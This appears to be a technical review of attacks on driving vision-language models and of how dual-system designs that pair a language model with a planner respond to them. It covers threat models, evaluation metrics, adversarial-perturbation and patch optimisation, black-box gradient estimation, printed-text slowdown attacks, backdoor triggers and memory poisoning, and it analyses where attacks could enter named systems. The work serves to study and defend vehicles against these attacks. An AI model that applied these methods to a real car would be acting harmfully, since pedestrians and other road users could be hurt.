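# Attacks and dangerous scenes in driving vision-language models, and how dual-system designs respond

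## Driving vision-language models and how attacks on them are measured

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. A driving vision-language model takes in images from a car's cameras and a written question or instruction, then describes the scene or states what the car should do. Some designs also output a path or control values, which makes them vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers hope these systems will handle unusual situations better than older driving software, which passes data through separate modules for detection, prediction and planning. They also hope the text will help people understand the car's decisions.

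Like other neural networks, driving vision-language models can make mistakes when someone alters an image in the right way, often only slightly. But a wrong answer about an image does not necessarily make the car drive wrongly, and studies of these attacks differ a good deal in how far they trace the effects from the model's answer to the car's driving.

### From camera images to a moving car

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, write the whole process in one line:

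$$a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta))$$

Here *x* is everything the system receives at time *t*: images from perhaps six to eight cameras, sometimes points from a laser scanner, an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the car's own speed and steering angle. *F* is the vision-language model with its learned parameters *θ*, and *H* turns the model's internal result into an action.

Inside *F*, a vision encoder cuts each image into small squares and converts them into tokens, the units on which a language model operates. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a system that converts an image of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 tokens. The language model receives the image tokens and the words of the instruction as one sequence, then generates its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. So altered pixels and altered words both enter the same sequence,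 and an early mistake in the output becomes part of the input for the rest.

The action may be text ("slow down"), a list of future positions, a speed and curvature over time, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake. *Alpamayo-R1* combines some of these forms. The model first writes a short reasoning trace, the text that explains its decision. NVIDIA's training examples tie each trace to decisions from a fixed list, such as "yield", which covers slowing or stopping for pedestrians. The model then produces a path of 64 points at tenth-of-a-second intervals, and a controller steers the car along it. In a dual-system design, the language module instead passes its judgement to a separate planner, which produces the path.

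### Five events at a crossing

Suppose a driving model is under attack as the car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing. The attack may change the model's description of the scene, so that it reports an empty crossing. It may change the recommended manoeuvre from yielding to keeping speed. The planned path may run across the crossing instead of ending in front of it. The attack may also change the car's actual motion, so that the car fails to slow down, and the car may hit the pedestrian.

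None of these events guarantees the next. A model can mistake the pedestrian for a cyclist and still yield. A planner with its own sensor data can stop the car whatever the language module recommends, and a controller that smooths the path can remove a brief kink before it affects the car's motion. The events also don't have to occur in order. The path can be wrong even when the description is correct, because training a model to produce both does not by itself make them consistent. *Alpamayo-R1* lists this mismatch among the limits of training by imitation alone.

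Researchers were drawing this distinction before language models were used in driving. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examines whether attacks that fool an object detector lead to collisions or traffic violations. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a system-level attack as successful only if the model's error influences later components and causes the whole system to fail. By that definition, the first three events at the crossing are steps towards a successful attack, and a study that stops there has not measured system-level success.

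### Attacks, dangerous scenes and bad images

The car may also fail at the crossing without an attacker. In a computed attack, someone searches for an adversarial perturbation, a change to the input calculated specifically to make the model err. In a threat-critical scene, the input is unaltered and the danger comes from the traffic or the layout, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van or the car in front brakes hard. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), a benchmark for driving vision-language models, includes simulated scenarios with pedestrian encounters, sudden braking and merging, which are difficult even without altered images. Ordinary image degradation, such as rain on the lens, low sun or motion blur, is a third category, in which the image is worse but nobody has intended the change or optimised it against the model.

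Two kinds of attack don't fit this division neatly. A printed-text attack places readable words in the scene so that the model treats them as information or a command, and a person can choose the words without computing anything. A backdoor is a hidden response, planted during training, that a chosen trigger sets off later. Both count as attacks because they are deliberate, even when they involve no perturbation.

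Researchers need to separate failures caused by an attack from those the model would make anyway. If a model misses the pedestrian in one out of ten approaches to a crossing on clean images and in three out of ten under attack, the attack accounts for two of the three misses. Researchers therefore need to test the same approaches with unaltered images. Ideally, they also test them with random noise of the same strength, to distinguish a model that fails under any noise from one that fails only under a computed pattern.

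### What the attacker can reach

Studies vary both an attacker's knowledge and the attacker's reach, which are separate. *When Alignment Fails* (2025), a work on robots in general, gives the usual definitions of knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, its weights and its gradients, which show how each small change to the input would shift the output. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Researchers use white-box tests to look for the worst case, while black-box tests better reflect what an outsider could do to a deployed system.

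In *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) assume the attacker can only add noise to the camera images and applies the same noise to every frame in a sequence. They reason that interfering with the camera's input is easier than accessing data inside the language module. That seems right, but adding noise to an entire frame still requires access to the image stream or something in front of the lens.

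An attacker at the roadside has fewer options and usually relies on an adversarial patch, a computed pattern confined to one area. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that people can print these patches and place them in the driving environment. A patch has to keep working as the car's distance and angle change. A roadside attacker may or may not know the model's internals. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) considers one who can only query the model, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights could design a patch with full knowledge of its internals and still be able to influence the car only by displaying the patch at the roadside.

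Because a driving model accepts text instructions, anyone able to write into that channel can also try to change the manoeuvre without altering a pixel. An attacker with access to the training data can instead plant a backdoor long before the drive, and afterwards needs only the trigger. *AttackVLA* (2025) contrasts backdoors with perturbations, which act when a trained model is running, and notes that the existing backdoors for vision-language-action models all rely on poisoned training data. For driving, *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses graffiti and cross-lingual text as triggers.

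### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model runs on recorded data and researchers score its output, which does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the vehicle and so changes the next image. Most closed-loop tests use a simulator, commonly the open-source CARLA, but a test in which the model drives a physical car is also closed-loop. A model that only answers in text needs another component to turn its answers into motion, such as a separate planner or a program that parses the text into control signals, and this component can introduce its own errors.

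*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how two widely used benchmarks differ. NAVSIM scores a single four-second planned path while the surrounding traffic follows a recording. Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in CARLA, executes the plan step by step, so errors accumulate, other road users react, and converting the path into steering and braking adds another source of error. Step-by-step execution can make an attack more or less effective. A small deviation may grow, because each one leaves the car in a situation less familiar to the model. The model may also correct its error as the car gets closer, since a pedestrian it missed at forty metres fills much more of the image at fifteen.

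Researchers don't fully agree on which tests are open-loop and which are closed-loop. Hu and colleagues describe NAVSIM as closed-loop, while Wang and colleagues count it as open-loop. Open-loop fits better because the model's plan never affects its next input. NVIDIA's simulator AlpaSim, which *Alpamayo-R1* uses, falls between the two. The model moves the car and the simulator updates the view to match, but other vehicles and pedestrians follow their recorded tracks and cannot react to the car.

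### The metrics

Attack success rate is the number of trials that meet a study's definition of success, divided by the number of trials. The rate depends heavily on that definition. Suppose a model answers correctly on 80 of 100 clean images, and under attack it gets 60 wrong, including the 20 it already had wrong and 40 new errors. The attack success rate is 60% if every wrong answer counts, but 50% if only the new errors count, out of the 80 images the model originally got right.

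Some studies instead report how much a benchmark score falls. For text answers, that score may include measures such as BLEU, which compare the wording with a reference answer and have little to do with driving. Zhang and colleagues therefore give linguistic quality less weight, and add that a fluent wrong answer may be harder for a driver to notice.

For paths on recorded drives the common measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned positions and those of the human driver:

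$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the planned position at step *t*, $p_t$ the recorded one, and *T* the number of steps. With invented deviations of 0, 1, 2 and 5 metres at four successive points, the error is 2 metres. It is 2 metres whether the car stops short of the crossing or rolls onto it, which is a serious drawback if the question is safety. A variant, minADE, lets the model propose several paths (six in *Alpamayo-R1*) and scores only the best. An attack could ruin five of the six and leave that number untouched.

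Other open-loop measures look at the danger more directly. Collision rate counts how often the planned path would have struck another road user, with no vehicle actually moving. NAVSIM's composite score, as Wang and colleagues give it, is

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C} + 5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12}$$

NC means no at-fault collision, and DAC means staying on the drivable area. A full violation of either reduces the score to zero. The rest of the score is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress.

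In closed-loop tests, route completion is the percentage of the route's length that the car covers. Driving score multiplies this by a penalty for each infraction and averages over all *n* routes:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{RC}_i \prod_{j=1}^{m_i} p_{ij}$$

where $\mathrm{RC}_i$ is the completion of route *i*, $m_i$ its number of infractions and $p_{ij}$ the factor for each. Hitting a pedestrian carries a factor of 0.50, hitting a vehicle 0.60 and running a red light 0.70. A car that knocks down a pedestrian and then finishes its route scores 50. So does a car that stops halfway, harms nobody and stays there until the run ends, at least under rules like those of *WZPlanner* (2026), which keep blocked runs in the average. A drop in driving score under attack therefore needs the collision counts beside it.

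Protocols also treat slow driving differently, which makes scores harder to compare. Under one protocol that Wang and colleagues describe, each slow-driving infraction multiplies the driving score by 0.70, while Bench2Drive's own protocol reports speed in a separate efficiency figure. An attack that only makes the car drive very slowly would therefore lower the driving score under the first protocol but could leave it unchanged under the second.

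Success rate here is the share of routes that the car completes successfully, so a successful attack lowers it. Definitions of success differ. Hu and colleagues define it as reaching the goal within a time limit. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive also requires the car to commit no traffic violation on the way.

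### One attack, several scores

In this invented example, a team drives the same simulated car towards an occupied crossing 100 times under one attack and counts each event.

| Event (invented figures) | Approaches out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Wrong description of the crossing | 80 |
| Wrong manoeuvre | 45 |
| Path runs across the crossing | 25 |
| Car fails to slow in time | 9 |
| Collision | 3 |

In 35 approaches, the description is wrong in a way that does not affect the decision. In another 20, the planner still chooses a path that stops the car despite the bad advice. In 16, a later image corrects the error while there is still room to brake, and in 6 the pedestrian has already stepped clear. The team could accurately report an attack success rate of 80% if it counts wrong descriptions, or 3% if it counts collisions. If one collision also occurs in 100 approaches without the attack, the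 difference is two collisions, which is too few to say much about the size of the effect.

### What each kind of test can show about a real vehicle

A test on recorded images can show that a model has a weakness, and often which one. *DriveHierarchy* points out that route-level outcomes such as a collision rarely reveal which ability failed, whereas questions about distance, hazards or likely behaviour can test each ability separately. For a real vehicle, though, a wrong answer shows only that bad advice could reach the next part of the driving system. A test on planned paths also shows the error entering the plan at a particular moment, but not whether it would persist into the next moment.

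Simulated driving tests can show whether a model's error leads to a collision. How well the results apply to real roads depends on how closely the simulated cameras, brakes and pedestrians resemble real ones, and on whether the simulated car has the other sensors and emergency braking of a production car. Tests with small physical vehicles use real light, lenses and printed patches, but their speeds and stopping distances are very different from a road car's.

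Only a full-size vehicle running its complete software tests the whole system, and the result is most reliable for that vehicle, software version and set of conditions. Even in such a test, researchers cannot responsibly put a pedestrian on a crossing to see whether the car stops, so they have to use a dummy or an empty road and infer from the car's motion whether it would have hit someone.

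## How dual-system designs join a language model to a planner

In the invented crossing example, the model recommended the wrong manoeuvre in 45 approaches, but in 20 of those the planner stopped the car anyway. Whether a real planner would do the same depends on how its designers joined it to the language model. Some planners receive a word such as "decelerate", some receive a rough path, and others receive the model's internal numbers, which people can't read. In some designs, the language model doesn't run for most of the drive.

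### Why developers pair the two

A car moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) covers a metre and a half in a tenth of a second, so its planner has to keep producing new paths. Language models are too slow for that. *Senna* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2024) reports that a single 11-token decision took 0.35 to 0.58 seconds on an RTX 4090, a high-end desktop graphics card. Its follow-up, *Senna-2* (Song, Chen et al., 2026), switched to a smaller language model but still could not run it ten times a second on a car's own hardware.

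Language models are also imprecise about positions. Tian, Gu and colleagues (2024) say they added a conventional driving system to *DriveVLM* because language models are weak at spatial reasoning and need heavy computation. Jiang and colleagues mention that a planner, on the other hand, may brake for a truck carrying traffic cones because it mistakes the cones for a roadblock. Developers hope to combine the language model's judgement with the planner's precision.

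Many authors call the language module "slow" and the planner "fast", but the labels aren't used consistently. Bench2ADVLM, a simulator test of driving models, uses "fast" for the models under test and "slow" for the adapter that turns their text into controls.

### Sending the planner a manoeuvre

Senna's language module takes images from six cameras and chooses one of three directions (left, straight or right) and one of four speed changes (accelerate, keep, decelerate or stop), which gives twelve possible messages to the planner. The system looks up a learned vector for the chosen manoeuvre and passes it to the planner, which also receives the camera images and the navigation command directly. The planner detects other road users, predicts their movements and produces the final path. At the processing speeds Jiang and colleagues measured, the planner can get a new message two or three times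 a second at best.

Senna's planner can detect a pedestrian on a crossing without relying on the language module. But Jiang and colleagues train it with the correct manoeuvre, calculated from what the human driver did next, and substitute the language module's choice only when the system is in use. During training the planner never receives a manoeuvre that conflicts with the road scene, so it has no examples of when to override one. *DriveMA* (2026) uses a single model that picks a manoeuvre and then generates a path, and it also trains the path stage on the human expert's manoeuvre.

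In Senna-2, a component between the language model and the planner combines the chosen manoeuvre with the language model's internal state, so the planner can receive different numbers with the same decision. Someone who checked only the language model's words could miss an attack that altered its internal state. The language model runs on its own schedule, and the planner uses the model's stored output between updates.

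Song and colleagues built Senna-2 because Senna's planned path often did not match the recommended manoeuvre. To measure the mismatch, they convert the first 1.5 seconds of each path into a manoeuvre and compare it with the recommended one. The average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed and spurious matches, is 0.637 for Senna and 0.760 for Senna-2.

Some of the agreement comes from fitting the message to the path during training, so it is less clear that the planner would more readily follow a false message. Where the language module and the planner disagree on a recorded drive, Song and colleagues correct both using the human driver's behaviour. In the last stage of training, the system drives through reconstructions of recorded scenes. They first adjust the planner, for example by shortening paths that bring the car within three seconds of a collision, and then adjust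 the language module to match the planner.

### Sending the planner a rough path

DriveVLM-Dual, the paired version of DriveVLM, has its language model predict a few coarse waypoints. A planner, which runs more often, refines them into the final path. *ETA* (Hamdan, Sima and colleagues, 2025) reports that DriveVLM-Dual's two-billion-parameter language model takes 300 milliseconds even after heavy optimisation, so new waypoints can arrive about three times a second. Accounts differ on what refines the waypoints. Tian and colleagues pair the language model with a traditional driving pipeline, while *SOLVE* (2025) describes the refining part as an end-to-end model, a single network that goes from sensor data to a path. Tian and colleagues also put the system on a production vehicle.

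A path carries more detail than a manoeuvre, which could give an attacker finer control over the car. A corrupted path could move the car half a metre towards a cyclist, which none of Senna's twelve messages can specify. But a planner that knows where the cyclist is can check a proposed path directly for a collision. It can't do this with the word "keep", which might be right at one distance from a crossing and wrong at another.

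### Calling the language model only when needed

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AdaDrive*, add a switch that decides at each step whether to run the language model. One image-processing stage supplies the switch, the planner and the language model. (*SOLVE* also shares visual features between its language model and planner.) The switch is a small network that calculates a number θ from those image features and turns the language model on or off accordingly. When the language model is on, the path is

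$$W = P(f + \theta\, g)$$

where *P* is the planner, *f* the image features and *g* the features that the language model produces. When it is off, the planner uses *f* alone. Either way the planner produces the path at every step.

No dataset labels the moments when a car needs a language model, so at each training step AdaDrive plans one path with the language model and one without, and compares both with the correct path. If the language model reduces the error by *d*, the training adds a penalty of max(0.3 − *d*, 0) for using it. Zhang and colleagues describe 0.3 as the margin the language model has to achieve, but by their formula using it is worthwhile whenever *d* exceeds 0.15, because the gain is then larger than the penalty.

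In simulated drives, the language model ran on an average of 28% of steps for one set of routes and 33% for a longer set. It ran more often at junctions and turns, at night and on dense city streets. FASIONAD also uses a switch to activate its language module when needed.

Zhang and colleagues describe AdaDrive's θ as reflecting confidence in the language model's output, but the system calculates it from the image features, before the language model has produced anything. If an attack causes the language model to give an absurd answer, the weight on that answer therefore can't fall in response.

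### Working half a second ahead

ETA is designed to give the planner a large model's analysis at every step without making the planner wait. The large model processes an image from half a second ago, and a forecasting network uses the car's speed and intended motion to predict what the large model's features would be now. A small model processes the current image to catch unpredictable events, such as a traffic light changing or a pedestrian suddenly appearing. An action network reads both sets of features and produces the path. The large model also processes several images in one batch, which uses more memory but saves time.

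With this arrangement, Hamdan and colleagues cut the delay from 102 to 50 milliseconds. The large model in their experiments is the image encoder of CLIP, a widely used network trained on pictures and captions. The parts exchange only features, not text, so nobody can check whether a message makes sense by reading it.

### Remembering corrected cases

According to Hamdan and colleagues, the fast part of LeapAD chooses an action by retrieving similar cases from a memory. When the fast part fails, the slow part, which uses GPT-4, reasons about the failure and adds the corrected action to the memory. The fast part controls ordinary driving, and the language model influences it later through the stored cases. Hamdan and colleagues object that a growing memory is hard to manage on changing roads and may not generalise well.

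LeapVAD also keeps a memory of corrected cases. In both designs, one answer from the language model can affect many later decisions. Researchers have since attacked LeapVAD with patches in simulation.

### How much the message changes the path

The ideal experiment would replace the message with a false one and measure how far the path moves. Most available evidence comes from a simpler comparison, in which researchers remove the message or supply the correct one.

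Jiang and colleagues did both on DriveX, a dataset of a million three-second driving clips. They measured how far the planned path was from the human driver's at three seconds:

| What the planner receives | Path error at 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| No message | 3.10 m |
| Coarse waypoints (their own reproduction of DriveVLM) | 3.00 m |
| Manoeuvre chosen by Senna's language module | 2.62 m |
| Correct manoeuvre | 2.24 m |

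Giving the planner the correct manoeuvre reduces the error by 0.86 metres. By the triangle inequality, the paths with and without it are at least 0.86 metres apart on average. They could be much further apart, since two paths can be equally far from the human's on opposite sides. The comparison doesn't show the most that a false message could change the path. The planners were also trained separately, so some of the difference may come from the training.

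These figures also give a rough estimate of how much error a wrong message adds. Senna's language module chose the correct manoeuvre in 71% of clips, and using its choices instead of the correct ones added 0.38 metres of error. If all of that came from the 29% it got wrong, a wrong message added about 1.3 metres on average.

An attacker could probably do more harm than ordinary mistakes do. Some ordinary mistakes are mild, such as "keep" instead of "decelerate" when the human driver barely slowed, but an attacker would choose the moment and direction of the error. If a car holds 15 m/s when it should be braking steadily to stop in 40 metres, after three seconds it is almost 13 metres further along than it should be.

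A small average shift in the path can also hide a large difference in safety. In one comparison from Song and colleagues, adding the language module reduced the error at the end of the path by about 13 centimetres, from 0.695 to 0.567 metres. In simulated drives through high-risk scenes, it reduced the share of clips with an at-fault collision from 28.8% to 14.4%, or from roughly 74 to 37 of the 256 test clips. The two measurements use different drives, and the path errors come from a general sample of driving in which the message presumably matters less.

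AdaDrive shows a similar dependence. On the shortest simulated routes tested, its driving score was 71.9 with no language model and 80.9 with the full system. The score was 77.9 when the language model ran at full weight every time the switch activated it, so scaling the model's contribution accounts for three of the nine points gained.

Song and colleagues also came close to the ideal experiment by replacing the language module's decision with a fixed one for a whole drive on an empty simulated road. The car's speed followed the decision whether it was "accelerate", "keep" or "decelerate". This shows that a replaced message can control the car's speed when nothing on the road contradicts it. A test with a pedestrian in front of the car would be more useful.

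Two of Song and colleagues' simulated failures with the older Senna come closer to that. In one, the language module correctly output "decelerate", but the planner responded too late and the car hit the vehicle ahead. In the other, the language module wrongly output "accelerate" while another vehicle was merging, and the car missed its chance to brake and collided with it. So a planner with its own cameras can still fail to correct a wrong message or to act on a correct one in time. Song and colleagues picked these examples to show Senna's faults, so they don't indicate how often either failure happens.

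### Where an attack could enter

The analysis below is based on the published designs, not on measurements. For each part of a design, it covers what input the part receives and what would happen if that input were wrong.

An attack reaches the planner most directly through the language module's message. An altered image or a printed-text attack changes the module's answer, and the planner receives a false manoeuvre or path. In Senna, the attacker has to change the answer enough to select a different one of the twelve manoeuvres, because the system looks up the same numbers whenever the manoeuvre is the same. Senna-2 and ETA lack that protection because they pass along internal features, which can shift gradually without any visible change in a decision.

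Sharing an image encoder between the language model and the planner makes a system harder to defend. In Senna-2 the planner has its own image network, so a perturbation computed to hide a pedestrian from the language module may not hide the pedestrian from the planner. In AdaDrive the same image features feed the language model, the planner and the switch. If a perturbation removes the pedestrian from those features, no part of the system has a correct view to check the others against. ETA falls between the two because its small model starts from the first eight layers of the same CLIP network as its large one. An attack that works on those layers may affect both models, although the layers could have diverged during training.

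Reusing public components also makes a white-box attack easier to prepare. Senna's language module uses a CLIP image encoder that Jiang and colleagues leave unchanged throughout training, so an attacker could study that encoder without having the rest of Senna. The attacker would then have full knowledge of the stage that first processes altered pixels, but wouldn't necessarily control the final manoeuvre, because Senna compresses and transforms the encoder's output.

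An attack could also target AdaDrive's switch. It could keep the switch off at a complicated junction, where the system would normally call the language model, and leave the planner to handle the scene alone. This attack would not need to pass false information between the two parts. The 71.9 score without a language model suggests how the system might perform if the switch stayed off for a whole drive. An attack could also turn the switch on at every step and slow the system down, or raise θ so that a corrupted answer counts for more. An attacker has the most influence over the path when they can produce both a false answer and a high θ, which depend on the same image.

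In LeapAD, an attack could still affect driving after the altered scene is gone. If a patch causes a failure, the slow part may process images that still contain the patch and store a wrong correction. The fast part may then retrieve that correction weeks later at a similar crossing with no patch. The effect would resemble a backdoor planted while the system is in use, without access to the original training data. This would require the fast part to fail, the slow part to analyze the failure incorrectly, and the later scene to be similar enough for retrieval. Senna-2's stored output poses a much weaker version of this problem, since the next update replaces it.

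### The crossing with three kinds of planner

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing 40 metres ahead. The planner's own image network detects the pedestrian, but an attack changes the language module's message to "keep speed". If the brakes can slow the car at 6 m/s², it needs about 19 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 1.4 seconds.

A planner that simply follows the message keeps going, even though it has detected the pedestrian. A correct message within those 1.4 seconds would still let the car stop. At Senna's slowest measured rate, one message every 0.58 seconds, two or three messages would arrive in that time, and the attack would have to corrupt all of them. That is hard for a roadside patch, which has to keep working as the car approaches.

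Now suppose the planner blends the message with its own judgement. To stop smoothly at the crossing, the car needs to brake at a steady 2.8 m/s². If the planner gives the message a weight *w*, and the message calls for no braking, the car brakes at only (1 − *w*) of that rate. It reaches the crossing at

$$v = v_0\sqrt{w}$$

where $v_0$ is its initial speed. Even a weight of 0.3 leaves it moving at 8.2 m/s, more than half its original speed. Continuous replanning helps a lot here. If the planner keeps recalculating how much braking it needs as the gap closes, the same weight brings the car to the crossing at about 2 m/s. AdaDrive adds features inside a network and doesn't average braking rates, so its real response could be stronger or weaker than this sum suggests.

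The third planner accepts advice only when it is more cautious than its own plan. It ignores "keep speed" and stops. That looks like the obvious choice, but the outcome changes with the kind of error:

| Situation | Follows the message | Blends the message | Accepts only caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "keep speed", planner detects the pedestrian | Drives on | Brakes too gently | Stops |
| Correct "stop", planner misses the pedestrian | Stops | Brakes too gently | Stops |
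| Both miss the pedestrian | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |
| False "stop", crossing is empty | Stops needlessly | Slows needlessly | Stops needlessly |

Having the planner accept only advice that makes it more cautious gives the best result when a pedestrian is present and either the language model or the planner reads the scene correctly. This rule can't help when a shared encoder misleads both. It also lets an attacker stop the car on an open road with traffic close behind. The rule is harder to apply to steering than to speed, because it isn't always possible to say whether swerving left or right is more cautious.

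Senna, Senna-2 and AdaDrive feed the message into a learned planner instead of applying such a rule, so their response to it can vary from scene to scene. The agreement scores suggest that Senna-2's planned path matches its message more often than Senna's does. But the scores don't separate out the cases where the message was wrong, which are the cases needed to place either system in this table.

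### Attacks that cause delay

An attack can also make the language module answer late. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) tested readable text placed in the camera's view that makes a model deliberate at length. A language model takes roughly the same time for each token, so a longer answer arrives later. They count the attack as successful if it delays the answer enough, even if the recommended manoeuvre stays the same.

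Han and colleagues searched for effective texts on Gemma3, then tested four of those texts on Gemma3, Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, all general-purpose models. They ran the models on A100 data-centre processors, using 3,000 road images that they had not used in the search, and instructed them to give a driving decision in one sentence. They repeated each run three times to reduce random variation in the timing.

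| Model | Slowdown across the four texts | Added delay at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 times | 29.54 s |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81 to 3.11 times | 69.53 s |
| Gemma3 | 2.25 to 6.96 times | 36.73 s |

One attacked run in twenty took longer than its clean run by at least the amount in the last column. Most added much less. Results also varied a lot with the images. On a separate subset of 100, one of the texts slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 16.75. Unrelated text on the same 100 images left the timing almost unchanged, at 0.97 to 1.04 times the clean value across the three models, so the wording caused the slowdown rather than the presence of more text.

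Han and colleagues also printed a text on A3 paper and placed it about 1.9 metres from the camera of a small robotic vehicle in an office. The text slowed Kimi-VL by a factor of 4.74 and the other two models by a factor of about 2. The test shows that the slowdown still occurs when the text is printed and seen through a real camera. The vehicle stood still, so the test doesn't show whether the slowdown occurs when a vehicle approaches the text at driving speed. The experiments didn't include a model trained for driving or a dual-system design.

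That limits how far the long delays apply to cars. In one of their examples, the model took 8.2 seconds to write a 115-token answer with unrelated text in the scene, which is already far too slow for driving. Under attack, it took 47.7 seconds to write 714 tokens. It produced 14 or 15 tokens a second in both cases, so the added delay came from the longer answer. Senna's decision is only 11 tokens long, and if the software stops the output there, a sign can add almost no delay. DriveVLM reasons step by step before it gives a path, which leaves much more room for delay. ETA's image encoder writes no answer and does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size, so this attack shouldn't affect it.

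Where a longer answer is possible, the effect of the delay depends on what the planner does while it waits. At 15 m/s, the car travels another 15 metres on old advice for each extra second. In the crossing example, the car has 1.4 seconds before it must brake. It travels almost 9 metres during a normal decision time of 0.58 seconds, which leaves about 0.8 seconds for any further delay. These numbers apply to a planner that needs the message to stop, and the delay has little effect on one that detects the pedestrian and brakes without waiting.

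Delay can also make a correct message dangerous. If the language module recommends "keep speed" while a crossing is empty, a planner still using that advice three seconds later may drive the car at a pedestrian who has since stepped out. Checking the message's content when it was written would not catch this problem, so the planner would need to account for the message's age. ETA's forecasting handles a known delay of half a second, but predicting what a pedestrian will do over several seconds is much harder.

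Han and colleagues suggest a limit on time or tokens, after which the system switches to a simpler policy. A dual-system design already has a planner that could take over. An attacker could then no longer keep the car following old advice indefinitely, but could still exclude the language model from the decision by making it reach the limit. AdaDrive would then rely on the planner alone in scenes for which it had called the language model.

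## Tests on recorded images: attacks that change the model's answers

Han and colleagues made models answer late, but most attacks on driving vision-language models aim to make the answer wrong. Researchers usually try these attacks first on recorded images. Even there, a change computed for one photograph and one question may stop working when the car moves a few metres or somebody rewords the instruction.

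### The attack objective

Most published attacks solve some version of this problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{v,\,q,\,\tau}\Big[L\big(F(\tau(v\oplus\delta),\,q),\,y\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{ or }\ \operatorname{area}(\delta)\le a$$

Here *δ* is the change, *v* a camera frame, *q* the prompt and *τ* a viewing condition such as distance, angle or brightness. The symbol ⊕ means adding the change to the frame or pasting it in. *F* is the model, *y* the correct answer and *L* the model's error. A common choice for *L* is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct answer. If an attack lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.1, *L* rises from 0.22 to 2.3. The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the frames, prompts and conditions that the attacker expects.

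The constraint keeps the change small. For noise over the whole image, *ε* is the most that any colour value may change, so *ε* = 16/255 allows a change of up to 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For a patch, *a* is the largest area it may cover. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as one that reports a stop sign that isn't there, maximises the probability of that answer instead.

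The average makes the attack hard because the same small *δ* is used for every frame and wording, and adding more of them tends to weaken its effect on each one.

### Following the gradient

A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient of *L* and follow it by repeating a small step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

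Each colour value moves by *α* in the direction that increases the error, and the clip pulls back any value past the limit. An image of 1600 by 900 pixels has over four million colour values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2024) traces the method from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step, through later versions that repeat the step, to projected gradient descent (PGD), which also starts from random noise.

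For a printed patch, the attacker averages the gradient over *K* simulated views:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\delta L\big(F(\tau_k(v\oplus\delta),\,q),\,y\big)$$

Expectation over transformation optimizes an attack patch across many simulated viewing conditions, such as different camera angles. A pixel change that helps the attack from one angle but hurts it from four others gets little weight, so the patch keeps the features that work from most positions. The method covers only the conditions that the attacker simulates.

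### Attacks that only query the model

A black-box attacker has no gradient but can estimate one. Natural evolution strategies do this by trying random changes and comparing the errors:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(\delta+\sigma u_i)-L(\delta-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a random pattern, and *σ* sets how strongly the attacker applies it. The attacker measures the error with the pattern added to the image and again with it subtracted. If adding it raised the error more, the estimate moves towards that pattern, and otherwise it moves away. With 50 patterns, each step needs 100 queries, so 300 steps need 30,000. At 0.35 seconds per query, the time Senna takes for its fastest decisions, the attack would need nearly three hours for one frame and one prompt.

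The method also needs an error that varies smoothly. A model that returns only the word "decelerate" will usually return it for both versions of the image, so the difference in error is zero. The attacker therefore needs probabilities or some graded comparison of longer answers.

Many attackers compute the change on a surrogate, an open model whose gradients they can calculate, instead of querying the target. They hope the change will also work on the target. Chung and colleagues point out that such changes tend to fit the surrogate too closely.

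### Reworded prompts and successive frames

In November 2024, Zhang and colleagues published ADvLM, which they present as the first visual attack designed for driving vision-language models. They argue that an ordinary perturbation fails in driving for two reasons. First, people phrase the same instruction differently. "Turn left ahead" and "turn left at the intersection" become different tokens, so the model may use the image differently. Second, the view keeps changing, so a noise pattern that covers a pedestrian in one frame may cover a parked car a second later.

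For the wording, ADvLM asks GPT-4V for paraphrases and computes the noise against a small library of them. It chooses the paraphrases $t_i$ of a prompt *t* that have the lowest penalty:

$$B(t,t_i)=\mathrm{SE}(t_i)+\beta\,D(t,t_i)$$

SE is semantic entropy, which is low when a model's answers keep the same meaning. *D* is one minus the similarity of the two prompts' word vectors. As printed, with a positive *β*, the formula favours paraphrases close to the original, which is odd for a step meant to add variety.

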